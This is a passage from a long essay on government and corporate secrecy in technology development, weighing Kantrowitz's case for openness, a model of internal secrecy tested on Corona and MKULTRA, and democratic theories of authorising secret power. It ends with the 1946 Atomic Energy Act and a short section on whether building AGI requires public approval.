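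Controlled fusion, the attempt to get useful energy from the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb, was a better example. The United States opened much of its research in 1958, after the physicist Igor Kurchatov had disclosed some Soviet research. By 1973 the most promising reactor design was the tokamak, a Soviet invention that American scientists could study and build. Even after 15 years of openness, Teller still called fusion power elusive.

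### Kantrowitz's "weapon of openness"

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor, made the case more fully in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He had run a laboratory whose powerful lasers later contributed to President Reagan's missile defence programme, according to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*. He accepted that publishing information helps rivals, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from openness than its rivals do.

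He argued that a secret project can fix errors that embarrass nobody important, but has more trouble with what he called "cherished errors", which powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. In open science a critic can attack such an error in a journal, where the people responsible can't silence him, whereas in a secret project he has to win a political fight against his superiors. Someone with a new idea has a similar problem in a secret project, because the usual way to get a hierarchy to listen is to persuade outsiders first.

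Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for ambitious projects. A team making a small improvement can plan most of the work beforehand, but a team attempting a large advance has to find out what works and will make many mistakes.

Kantrowitz's next premise was that secrecy protects failure and corruption. A 1982 order signed by Reagan forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz took the list as a sign of what they were tempted to do. He thought the habit spreads as people copy colleagues who get away with it. A new organisation can use secrecy well for a while because its recruits arrive with better habits, which was how he explained the success of secret American research in the Second World War.

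Openness may also attract better people. This idea comes more from Teller and the task force than from Kantrowitz, who said only that scientists who cannot publish depend instead on pleasing their superiors. In *The Secrecy Charade*, an early 1980s article in *Reason*, Teller argued that scientists in a democracy find secret work burdensome and that a country may need their enthusiasm to survive.

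Kantrowitz's essay includes an example from cryptography. Admiral Inman, the former NSA director, had objected to open research because a few mathematicians with no access to secrets might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that Inman was assuming a small open programme could find things that foreign secret agencies would miss, in which case it might also find things that the NSA had missed.

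The history of cryptography supports him only in part, because secret organisations were the first to discover both public-key methods and differential cryptanalysis.

### How strong is the essay's evidence?

Kantrowitz's essay contains very little evidence. He observed that technology had advanced fastest where there was most openness, as in western Europe and America during the industrial revolution. But those places also had capital, growing markets and much else, and he didn't try to separate their effects. He also didn't compare a sample of secret projects with open ones. He admitted that researchers, himself included, start out biased towards openness.

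Critics of Kantrowitz's essay have asked why private companies, most of which develop products in secret, don't fail in the way he predicted. Kantrowitz could reply that customers punish a company's mistakes, and that he objected to work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. This is a fair answer, but it implies that a secret project can avoid this kind of failure if something other than publicity exposes its errors.

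The critics also doubted that secret organisations get steadily worse. The NSA and the large defence contractors had done secret work for decades by the 1980s without any obvious decline since the 1950s. Bigger budgets could have masked a decline, but Kantrowitz needed to show that one had happened. A government can reasonably keep a valuable secret if the harm from secrecy stays steady, but if the harm keeps growing, it will eventually outweigh the secret's value. The only reason the essay gives to expect growing harm is a plausible story about how corruption spreads. It also doesn't specify how long the good early period lasts, which makes the theory hard to test.

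The Defense Science Board had a different explanation for why secrecy worked in wartime. Most of the best American scientists were then doing secret research full time, so even a closed project could draw on a wide range of talent. By 1970, most of the country's best scientists had little or no connection with military work. On this account, a secret project suffers when people who could help are outside it, even if its own staff are honest.

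Kantrowitz thought openness would strengthen the United States even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. Frederick Seitz, who later chaired the task force, had been less sure in 1955. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* quotes him and Eugene Wigner warning that it would be "very hard to stay ahead" if the other side learned everything the Americans knew but the Americans did not learn what it had discovered.

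### Three fields that opened up

The task force offered three examples of technologies that had benefited from openness:

- The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research.
- Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up in the United States and abroad after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s.
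- Transistors developed over about 20 years of mostly open research, and the task force thought it "highly questionable" that they would have done as well in secret.

These examples fit the argument but don't establish it. Many scientists and engineers left war work in 1945 and 1946, and companies that had made radar sets needed something else to sell, so electronics might have boomed anyway. When the government declassified reactor research, it also began letting private companies own reactors and helped pay for some of them. The transistor example has no secret period to compare with the open one. The task force also chose fields that had done well and did not look for any that had opened up and then stagnated.

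The computing example is still fairly persuasive when compared with Britain's Colossus, whose engineers could not publish, sell or openly build on their work. But Britain was also much poorer than the United States after the war, so secrecy was only one of the country's handicaps.

The task force also reported that laboratories doing highly secret work were finding it harder to hire the most capable scientists. One member predicted that American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre" within a decade if the trend continued. According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar complaint in 1949.

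Many academics were avoiding military work in 1970 because of the Vietnam War, so secrecy alone can't explain any trouble that secret laboratories had in keeping good researchers. During the 1970s, Lockheed's engineers worked out in secret how to build a stealth aircraft. That one success doesn't prove that the laboratories kept their best people, but it is evidence against the forecast that they would lose them.

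### Why a manager might choose not to look

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) makes the strongest argument that secrecy can speed up a technology. Most research on organisations finds that sharing ideas helps innovation, yet secretive agencies have produced many radical inventions. The paper argues that this is because some ideas look too risky or disreputable for any manager to approve, and secrecy lets people test them before seeking approval.

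Some secrecy is internal, with staff hiding their work from colleagues and superiors as well as from foreigners. Agencies allow this because a spy or leaker can reveal only what he knows, but it also lets researchers start work that their managers would have forbidden.

Their mathematical model has two people, a researcher and a manager, who both want the organisation to succeed. Nobody knows whether an idea is worth developing until it has had a pilot test. Approving the test causes political damage, such as blame for wasting money or harming somebody, and approving the finished product causes further damage. Whoever makes a decision suffers the full damage from it, while the other person, who works in the same place, suffers a fraction.

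Suppose the test has a one in five chance of success and a successful product is worth 100 to each of them. Approving the test costs the person who decides 15, approving the product costs that person 40, and each decision costs the other person a quarter as much. If the test needs the manager's approval, he expects to gain 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12, which is less than 15, so he rejects the test.

The researcher, however, has reason to run the test in secret. She would bear the full 15, but if the test succeeds, the manager will approve the product and she will bear only a quarter of the 40. Her expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18, which is more than 15, so the test is worth running. She and the manager have the same aims and face the same costs, and they disagree only because each would be authorizing a different part of the project.

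The manager may suspect what she is doing. In the model he can find out for free, but once he knows, he has to stop the work or take responsibility for it:

| The manager's choice | What he can expect |
|---|---|
| Look, and let the test continue | 12 − 15 = −3 |
| Look, and stop the test | 0 |
| Don't look | 12 − 3.75 = 8.25 |

He does best by not looking. If the test fails or causes a scandal, he can say he did not know, and if it succeeds, he can approve the product.

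This reasoning needs a limit on how bad the hidden work might be. In this version of the model, the researcher sets that limit because she would not start anything that cost her more than 18. But she could lie about her results. Joseph and Poznansky therefore argued that a manager should choose an "unscrupulous patriot", someone untroubled by the research who would hate to see the country adopt a product that does not work. Such a person may report her results honestly, but reluctance no longer limits what she will do to get them.

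### Corona and MKULTRA

Joseph and Poznansky tested the model on two CIA programmes. Corona, the spy satellite, began as part of an Air Force project that was classified but fairly open internally. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, had to personally approve any mock-up or experimental vehicle, and Congress received the programme's details. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit. The White House wanted to cut spending and promote the peaceful use of space, so Quarles had little to gain from a bold decision and refused to start serious development.

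Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the satellite, then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it was replacing the project with a scientific satellite, while the real work continued in secret under the CIA, whose director could spend money without accounting for it. President Eisenhower eventually approved the secret project, called Corona, in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope.

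Corona supports the first half of the theory better than the second. It shows a manager blocking a good idea in a relatively open organisation, but nobody secretly tested a satellite and then surprised him with the results. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved Corona, which showed that satellites worked and made them politically urgent. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledged this by treating the period after Sputnik as a separate case. Eisenhower might have approved an open programme by then too.

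MKULTRA was the CIA's search for a way to control people's minds. American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had already found one. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run the programme and exempted its first $300,000 from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge. In San Francisco, sex workers brought men to a CIA safe house, where officers drugged and watched them.

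Later in 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window, within weeks of Gottlieb's staff secretly giving him LSD. Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticising his judgement but did not formally reprimand him or order a wider audit. A senior official had warned that a reprimand would damage the "spirit of initiative and enthusiasm". It looks very much as if Dulles chose not to find out more. But Gottlieb never explained why he hid details from his superiors, so we can only infer his motive. Richard Helms, who ranked between him and Dulles, also knew at least some of those details.

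After nearly a decade of experiments, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. Joseph and Poznansky took his admission as a sign that he was the kind of honest patriot their model requires. The case also fits Kantrowitz's argument, because outside doctors would probably have objected to the experiments and doubted their value much sooner.

The same mechanism could produce both programmes because the model's political cost includes very different reasons for rejecting a project. Quarles risked looking wasteful if a satellite failed. Anyone who approved drugging strangers risked prosecution, which they would have deserved. Internal secrecy lowers both risks, and a manager who does not look into his staff's work cannot tell which kind they are taking. In the model, harm to the people in the experiment matters only if the agency's staff might be punished for it or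 feel guilty about it.

These two cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they can't show how often secret research succeeds, as Corona did, or fails, as MKULTRA did, and nobody outside the agencies can count the other secret projects. Joseph and Poznansky expected most secret ideas to fail, and mentioned the CIA's attempt to turn cats into listening devices.

### When each effect should dominate

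Kantrowitz thought ambitious projects needed openness most because they involve the most mistakes, while Joseph and Poznansky thought they needed secrecy because no manager would approve them. These claims are compatible if they apply at different times. An idea first has to survive long enough for somebody to test it. Later it needs a wide range of people to find its faults. Joseph and Poznansky also thought secrecy was an advantage early in a project and openness was an advantage late.

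In *Secrecy versus Openness*, George Dyson named digital computing, satellite reconnaissance and GPS as fields in which openness had proved right. In at least two of these fields, openness came after the American government had paid for the risky early work. It built its first spy satellites in secret, and GPS began as a military system.

The task force recommended almost the reverse, with open research at the start and secrecy as a design neared production. It was thinking about foreign rivals, while Joseph and Poznansky were thinking about superiors who could refuse a project. A government could follow both recommendations by protecting early research from anxious managers and finished designs from foreign spies, and neither requires keeping competent critics away from the work.

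Secrecy should do less damage when a test plainly succeeds or fails than when people can argue about what the results mean, because a team that can see its own failures has less need of outside critics. Corona's first dozen or so missions returned no film, and everyone involved could see that they had failed. The team kept correcting faults until August 1960, when a capsule brought back pictures. Gottlieb's mind-control experiments gave no such clear result, so he could go on for years without learning much.

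The argument for early secrecy is much weaker when failure would harm outsiders. A manager who refuses to risk a failed prototype may simply be too cautious, since the loss would fall mainly on the organisation. But when a test could injure people who have not agreed to it, the manager's fear of blame is one of the few things protecting them.

A legislature could forgive managers for failed prototypes but hold them fully responsible for harm to outsiders, even if the managers didn't know about it. Forgiving failed prototypes would have made Corona easier to approve openly. In the example above, a manager who bore the full loss from a hidden test would expect to lose 3 by not looking, so he would look and stop the test. But as Joseph and Poznansky noted, closer supervision means more people know the secret, which gives foreign spies more chances to learn it.

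## Can a democracy authorise what its citizens are not told?

Secrecy may help a government develop a technology without giving it any right to control that technology in secret. People who object to secret control often argue that power in a democracy comes from the people, who cannot grant a power they have never heard of. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In a democracy, officials have a right to hold power over people only if those people have authorised it.
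2. People can authorise a power only if they know what they are authorising.
3. Secret control prevents people from knowing this.
4. So officials who control a technology in secret have no right to that power.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so a defender of secret control has to reject or weaken at least one. Authorising a power means approving it through elections and the institutions that elected representatives set up. It can't require every citizen's personal agreement, since no government could meet that standard.

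Elections can go wrong when voters lack the relevant facts. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had found evidence against this "missile gap", but his opponent could not reveal it. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, thought this secrecy might have affected the result, because Kennedy won very narrowly. Nobody can show that it did, but many people voted without knowing that the government had good reason to doubt one of the campaign's main claims.

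### Should experts decide?

Defenders of guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, reject the first premise. They think power should go to a small group with exceptional knowledge and good character, because most people cannot judge difficult questions well. Nuclear strategy looks like a good candidate for guardianship, since it is highly technical and a mistake could kill millions.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a related defence of secrecy. He judged actions by their consequences, and thought some acts, such as certain lies, do good only if they are rare. If everyone learned that such lies were permissible, too many people would tell them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he concluded that an "enlightened few" might have to keep some moral rules to themselves, and say little about their belief that secrecy can make an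 act right.

Officials often use a simpler version of this defence, saying that other people would agree with them if they knew what the officials know. That may be true, but nobody without access to the secret can check.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl replied to the case for guardianship. He argued that Americans had in practice handed decisions about nuclear weapons to guardians, and that governing well takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Technical experts can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but they have no special competence to judge whether it is right to threaten to kill them, or how much risk of war to accept to deter an invasion. Even the technical side of nuclear strategy draws on so many fields that nobody is an expert in all of them.

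Dahl's reply shows only that experts have no better claim than ordinary citizens to make the moral choices, not that citizens would decide well. Under his argument, voters can still delegate technical work such as designing warheads to specialists, as long as voters choose the aims of that work and can take the power back from anyone who misuses it. But unless voters know something about how the specialists are using the power, they will have no reason to take it back.

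How much radioactive fallout to accept in return for testing nuclear weapons was partly a moral question, and citizens needed the facts to answer it. Secrecy about fallout made this difficult in the 1950s and 1960s. Quist thought that unnecessary secrecy had probably done much to destroy the public's trust in the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme.

### Does necessity justify secrecy?

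An official can accept that power normally needs authorisation and still claim that an emergency overrides this requirement. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project this way, calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argued in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that necessity cannot give officials this authority.

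The usual defence is that officials must respect democratic accountability unless the danger passes some threshold. Mokrosinska objected that officials can say they must lower the threshold whenever an unforeseen danger arises, and nothing in the principle prevents this. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet found the same weakness in emergency laws, where a government can claim that a new emergency justifies suspending the law's own definition of an emergency.

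This objection is not decisive against emergency powers in general. The law allows people to kill in self-defence, and this exception has not made the law against murder ineffective. But a court can examine the evidence when somebody pleads self-defence. When officials claim that a secret is necessary, they usually hold the evidence themselves, so Mokrosinska's worry is more serious in their case.

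She allowed that secrecy might still be vindicated, a term she took from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated if people looking back have, all things considered, no reason to regret it, even though it was wrong and nobody could have justified it in advance. Whether an act is vindicated may depend on whose regrets count. Many Americans were glad in 1945 that their government had built the bomb in secret, but the people of Hiroshima had not authorised American power over them and had obvious reasons for regret. Even a perfectly informed American electorate could have authorised the bomb only on its own behalf.

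### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant suggested a way to tell which secrets are unjust without publishing them. He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim", the general principle behind them, "is incompatible with publicity". Kant took it as a sign that a principle is unjust if officials have to hide it because announcing it would turn everyone against them and defeat their purpose.

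One of Kant's examples was a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, other small states would unite against it, so the policy fails the test. Kant recognised that passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce his plans and carry them out anyway.

A surprise defence plan is a hard case for Kant's publicity test. Suppose a country intends to ambush any invading army at a certain mountain pass. If it publishes this plan, the invaders will take another route, so the plan seems to fail the test. But few people would call the ambush unjust for that reason. The country could state its principle more generally, saying that it keeps its battle plans secret from anyone who attacks it. It can announce this without helping an invader, so the plan now passes.

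Kant did not specify how general the description should be, so dishonest officials can pass his test by describing a plan vaguely. The CIA could not have announced that it would drug strangers without their knowledge, but it could easily have announced that it would do whatever research the country's safety required. The philosopher David Luban proposed a revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound. If announcing a plan would make it fail, that is evidence of injustice only if whatever would defeat it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. An invader who learned of an ambush would change his route, but this does not count against the ambush because he has no right to a safe route. The need to hide the CIA's experiments from the men it drugged counts heavily against the experiments, since the men had every right to refuse.

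The repaired test also separates two parts of the atomic bomb project's secrecy. Germany had no justified claim to learn how to build the bomb. Congress might have refused to fund it, but deciding what to fund is one of Congress's main jobs. By Luban's standard, hiding the spending from legislators is therefore much harder to defend than hiding the design from Germany. But the test requires people to agree on who has good grounds to object, so it cannot settle a dispute about that.

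In *Not So Exceptional*, the political scientist Michael Colaresi (2014) pointed out that both Kant and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a strong advocate of open government, accepted some secrecy for national security. One of Colaresi's examples of useful secrecy was Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944, which depended on deceiving Germany about where the troops would land.

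### Approving the rules instead of the secrets

Kant's test relies on an imaginary public, so officials can apply it in private and decide that they have passed. An official convinced that his policy is right will nearly always believe that reasonable people would approve of it. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) asked for a real public decision instead. Citizens may want policies that work only if the details stay secret, but they cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see. Thompson would let officials keep some policies secret as long as citizens can openly debate and approve the rules that allow this secrecy.

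People may be able to authorise something without knowing everything about it. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing the surgeon's technique if she understands the operation's purpose and main risks. Similarly, voters can approve of undercover policing without knowing the officers' names.

*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* draws on what philosophers call the content-independence of authority. A law binds people because of who made it and how, not because each person has judged its content to be good. If authority works this way, officials can have authority to give orders that citizens never see. But citizens would still need to know which offices hold this authority and what its limits are, or they could not tell an authorised order from an abuse.

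In 1996 Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann proposed a stricter rule. Under it, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that its details are secret. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. For example, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them, but could conceal their locations.

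Halperin and Hoffman (1976), in *Secrecy and the Right to Know*, had already drafted something similar for the United States. They wanted Congress, instead of the president, to write the rules for classification, and the courts to enforce them. Their rules divided information into three groups:

| Treatment | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Always published | The concepts and costs of weapons; the existence, budgets and functions of intelligence agencies; American forces in combat; illegal actions |
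| Presumed secret | Details of advanced weapons; military plans; details of current negotiations; codes and the identities of spies |
| Weighed case by case | Everything else, which officials must publish unless the likely harm to security clearly outweighs its value to public debate |

These rules would work well for an aircraft like the F-117. The government could announce that it was building aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and roughly what they cost, without revealing their shape. The rules would have worked badly for the Manhattan Project, because the concept of the bomb was a valuable secret. Publishing the concept and cost in 1943 would have revealed to Germany that the United States considered an atomic bomb worth an enormous investment. Halperin and Hoffman were writing in peacetime, and a wartime law might have needed an exception for such cases.

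Citizens cannot approve rules they are not allowed to read. This is an objection to the classified list that the US Patent Office uses to screen inventions, and to the government's unpublished framework for testing advanced AI models. Publishing some rules might help people evade them, but officials can usually publish who makes a decision, on what general grounds, and who can overrule it.

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that combining secrecy with power over others creates such a risk of abuse that the people who want the secrecy should have to justify it. She did not assume that secrecy is usually wrong, since people need some of it to protect their privacy and unfinished work. But she thought that people with power over others should publish unless they could show that publication would do serious harm. Halperin and Hoffman's third group applies much the same standard,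 which can work only if somebody other than the officials involved sees the evidence.

### Why deep secrets are harder to justify

Rules that citizens have approved can cover a shallow secret fairly well, because people who know the secret exists can argue that the rules don't allow it. Citizens can't ask whether the rules cover a deep secret, because they don't know there is one. Gutmann and Thompson wrote that citizens are then "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers".

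For this reason Scheppele, who introduced the distinction, considered deep secrets presumptively unjust. Pozen added that someone who hides a secret's existence may be especially embarrassed by it, or may care less about the people deceived. This is only a clue to motive, because the host of a surprise party also hides that there is a secret.

The best defence of deep secrets is that some secrets stop working once the target suspects them. If German commanders had suspected that Britain was reading Enigma messages, they could have changed their ciphers. The disappearance of American physicists' papers helped convince Georgy Flerov that the United States was working on a bomb. For this reason, government agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which Americans call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such refusals can be compatible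 with publicity if people have openly debated the permitted grounds for them and somebody can check that officials keep to those grounds.

But a secret that must be deep to an enemy can be shallower within the government. Pozen proposed making secrets shallower without publishing their contents, for example by consulting Congress and adding checks inside the executive branch. Telling more legislators about the bomb would have increased the risk of a leak, but probably not by much, since the project already employed about 125,000 people. Legislators would have known more than most of those workers did. That is a reason to choose them carefully, but it does not justify telling almost none of them.

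### Who checks the overseers?

Sagar argued in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that letting legislators or judges see the secrets does not resolve citizens' worry that officials might hide abuses. If a committee examines the secrets behind closed doors and reports that all is well, citizens have to trust the committee instead of the officials, without seeing the evidence they would need to judge whether it deserves their trust.

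Some failures of oversight are practical. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, including Ron Wyden, first learned from the news media in December 2005 that the president had authorised wiretaps without warrants. American judges had the power to review classified documents but usually accepted the executive's word that disclosure would do harm.

Better access could fix these failures, but Sagar thought a deeper problem would remain. A committee controlled by the president's party may protect him, while one controlled by his opponents may use secrets against him. A dissenting member can appeal to voters when the committee works in public, but on a secret committee she would have to break the rules to do so.

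Leakers avoid this problem because they don't need anyone's permission, and Sagar thought they exposed more abuses than official overseers did. But nobody elected them or the journalists they talk to, and readers often can't check an anonymous source. The *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller relied on such sources for stories about Iraqi weapons programmes that helped make the case for war in 2003, and nobody found the weapons. Other journalists later exposed the weaknesses in her reporting, which gave Sagar some hope that a competitive press could police itself.

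In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar accepted leaks as "bitter medicine" and proposed conditions for a justified one. Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of the book, lists them:

- The leak reveals an abuse of public authority.
- The evidence is clear and convincing.
- The leak does not threaten public safety disproportionately.
- It is as limited in scope and scale as possible.
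- The leaker acts openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross enough to justify anonymity.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought Edward Snowden had met most of these conditions, though people disputed whether his leak had been limited enough or had endangered anyone. He was more troubled that Snowden had fled instead of defending himself in court. Sagar's conditions help outsiders judge a leak afterwards, but they do not make the leaker accountable beforehand, because he decides for himself whether he has met them.

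Aftergood also found Sagar too pessimistic about official checks. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel of executive branch officials that heard classification appeals completely overturned the agency's decision in 27% of cases and partly overturned it in another 41%. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a lot of information about nuclear weapons work that her predecessors had kept secret. Congress had overturned long-standing barriers to publishing intelligence budgets. Sagar had cited these budgets in 2007 as an example of information that nobody could get the government to release.

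These cases show that officials will sometimes overrule other officials, even on national security. But we can learn little about deep secrets from the panel's record, because people can appeal only about documents they know or suspect exist.

Sagar also set a very high standard when he argued that citizens cannot rationally trust overseers without access to secret information. People often trust a jury without hearing its deliberations, because they know how the court chose the jurors and that both sides could challenge the evidence. Citizens could have similar grounds to trust a committee if its members came from rival parties and any member could force a second review. They would have better grounds if they could also see how well the committee had judged in the past.

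### Disclosure after a delay

Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) argues that a democracy can keep secrets and still earn its citizens' consent if legislators, freedom of information laws and the press can expose secret decisions once the need for secrecy has passed. Officials who expect exposure have a reason to behave well in the meantime. Later disclosure also lets citizens judge past decisions without revealing current plans to an enemy, and they may be more willing to support secret programmes if they know that abuses will come out.

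Bentham had defended the same approach in the nineteenth century. He argued that the harm from publishing a secret eventually ends but the benefit of public scrutiny lasts. But he admitted that it might be impossible to fix a disclosure date in advance in defence and foreign affairs. Sagar saw this as a serious weakness, because the executive usually decides when disclosure is safe. Officials can also destroy the evidence, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A later president may help to hide a predecessor's secrets. In 2001 President George W. Bush, whose father had been Reagan's vice president, gave sitting presidents the power to withhold former presidents' papers, shortly before many of Reagan's were due for release.

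A legislature can take decisions about secrecy away from the people with something to hide. In 1992 Congress passed a law setting up an independent review of secret records about President Kennedy's assassination. The review led to the release of millions of pages, in many cases over the objections of the agencies that had classified them.

Delayed disclosure can also partly answer Sagar's doubts about trust. Suppose an independent body publishes 100 randomly chosen decisions that an oversight committee made ten years ago, and none of them approved an abuse. If 3% of all the committee's decisions had approved abuses, the chance of drawing a sample with none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Citizens would therefore have good evidence that the committee had rarely approved abuses, without seeing every secret. The sample could not include unrecorded decisions or abuses that officials had hidden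 from the committee, and it could easily miss a single disastrous decision.

### When the effects cannot be undone

Disclosure after a delay works best for decisions that officials make repeatedly and can reverse. If citizens learn that an agency has been reading their messages illegally, they can end the surveillance, punish those responsible and compensate some of the victims. These remedies would not undo a nuclear attack or the release of a deadly disease. Sagar quoted Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that "many peoples cannot await the results of their errors without perishing".

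Exposure also deters people less when it is distant. If the records come out after 25 years, an official who makes a terrible decision at 55 will be 80 before the public hears of it. Some technologies might give the people who control them enough power to prevent disclosure or ignore it.

Halperin and Hoffman argued that public debate has to come early enough to affect the decision. They were discussing secret promises to other countries that could lead to war. They compared announcing these promises at the last moment to showing someone a criminal law only when the police arrest him. The same objection applies to a secret technology if citizens first hear of it after it has harmed them or made somebody too powerful to remove.

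An irreversible decision therefore needs a check before anyone carries it out. Sometimes the public can debate the general question, such as whether the country should ever bomb a city, without learning about a particular weapon. When even that would reveal too much, people outside the project, with no stake in it, should see the plans and have the power to delay them. This is much weaker than public approval, and citizens would still have to trust these reviewers, but the reviewers could at least say no before the plans were carried out.

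Publication can also be irreversible, because a government can release a secret bomb design later but cannot make people forget one it has published. The danger of permanent harm is therefore a reason to be open about a technology's existence, purpose and rules, since citizens need to know these to object. It is also a reason to be much more careful with instructions for building the technology.

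### Does building general AI need approval?

Private companies can also gain power that nobody has authorised. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, applied the demand for authorisation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a computer system that matches or beats the median human at every cognitive task. They argued that AGI could change economies and politics more than any earlier invention, so the people it would affect should decide whether anyone builds it. They called it "self-evidently undemocratic" to leave the choice to a few people at a few companies.

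Most proposals for governing AI offer what Lazar and Pascal called guardrails, rules that limit the harm from a technology while its development continues. They wanted the public to decide first whether to go ahead at all, and cited human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology. They also distinguished democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks the public for its views still chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, especially when investors have put in tens of billions of dollars. If the public approved AGI, they thought the government should build up its own AI research alongside that of private companies, and that this public research should serve only the public interest.

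Lazar and Pascal did not think safety alone would be enough. If AGI governed better than people did, societies might gradually hand over more decisions until citizens no longer set their own priorities. Even if engineers had designed the system to be controllable, people might fail to use the controls. They wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model, and they described existing systems as far from AGI. AI has since advanced enough to make their question more urgent.

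One objection is that free societies do not usually require public permission to invent things. Nobody held a vote on the printing press or the personal computer, though both changed politics. People may normally develop whatever the law does not forbid, and elected legislatures can step in when they see a danger. Leading AI companies have announced plans to build AGI. If legislators know this and choose not to stop them, the public's representatives have arguably permitted it.

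This is a strong objection to requiring a vote on AI research in general, but it assumes that legislators know enough to make a choice. A company can be open about its goal while hiding how close it is or what its unreleased models can do. Legislators who do nothing because they don't know these things have not given informed approval. They also need time to act, and they may not have it if a company reveals a powerful system only after others depend on it.

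Voters would also find it hard to approve or reject AGI as a single project. Lazar and Pascal themselves compared defining it to "pinning Jell-O to a wall". Voters in one country also could not give approval on behalf of people elsewhere who might be affected. Requiring permission in advance is easier to justify for specific steps that could give a developer great power over other people and would be hard to reverse. Many democracies let scientists study nuclear physics freely but require a licence to operate a reactor.

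## Did public ownership of atomic energy make it less secret?

In 1946 Congress passed a law that moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian agency and made the government the owner of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The same law made most information about atomic energy secret by default.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

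Congress argued mainly about how much power the armed forces should have over atomic energy. In 1945 War Department lawyers drafted a bill that many atomic scientists opposed because they thought it would leave military officers in charge. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians and placed few restrictions on research. Its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information".

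In February 1946 Americans learned that Canada had arrested 22 people in a Soviet spy case. General Groves told the senators working on McMahon's bill that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed on information about the bomb project. By April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the senators had given the military an official role and added a "draconian" secrecy provision under the new heading "Control of Information". The House later added a requirement that the FBI investigate every employee with access to the secrets. McMahon and the scientists got their civilian agency, but it was much more secretive than the one they had proposed.

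Truman signed the Act in August. Its main arrangements were:

- Five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, formed the Atomic Energy Commission and ran the whole field, including bomb production.
- The government owned all fissile material and licensed related equipment and activities.
- A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, oversaw the commission.
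- A Military Liaison Committee could advise on military matters, but the commissioners had the final say.

*The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), called this an unprecedented federal intrusion into private enterprise. It was also a fairly strong form of public control, because voters could replace the president and the legislators who supervised the commission.

The Act also created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as Physics World quotes it, as well as data on producing fissile material or using it for power. Such data stays secret until the government releases it. The Act did not use the phrase "born secret", but Wellerstein considered its wording broad enough for people to read it as making such data secret from the start, whoever came up with it.

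According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

One stated purpose of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) was to permit enough sharing of information "to encourage scientific progress", but it put defence and security first. The commission released little in its early years, and scientists complained that they could not tell what they were allowed to publish. Public ownership probably made secrecy easier to enforce, since nearly everyone who worked with fissile material worked for the commission or one of its contractors.

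### A plan for an international owner

Some physicists thought no single country should control the bomb, however well its own citizens supervised it. Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over how to control the bomb. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how to verify an agreement or what to do with existing weapons.

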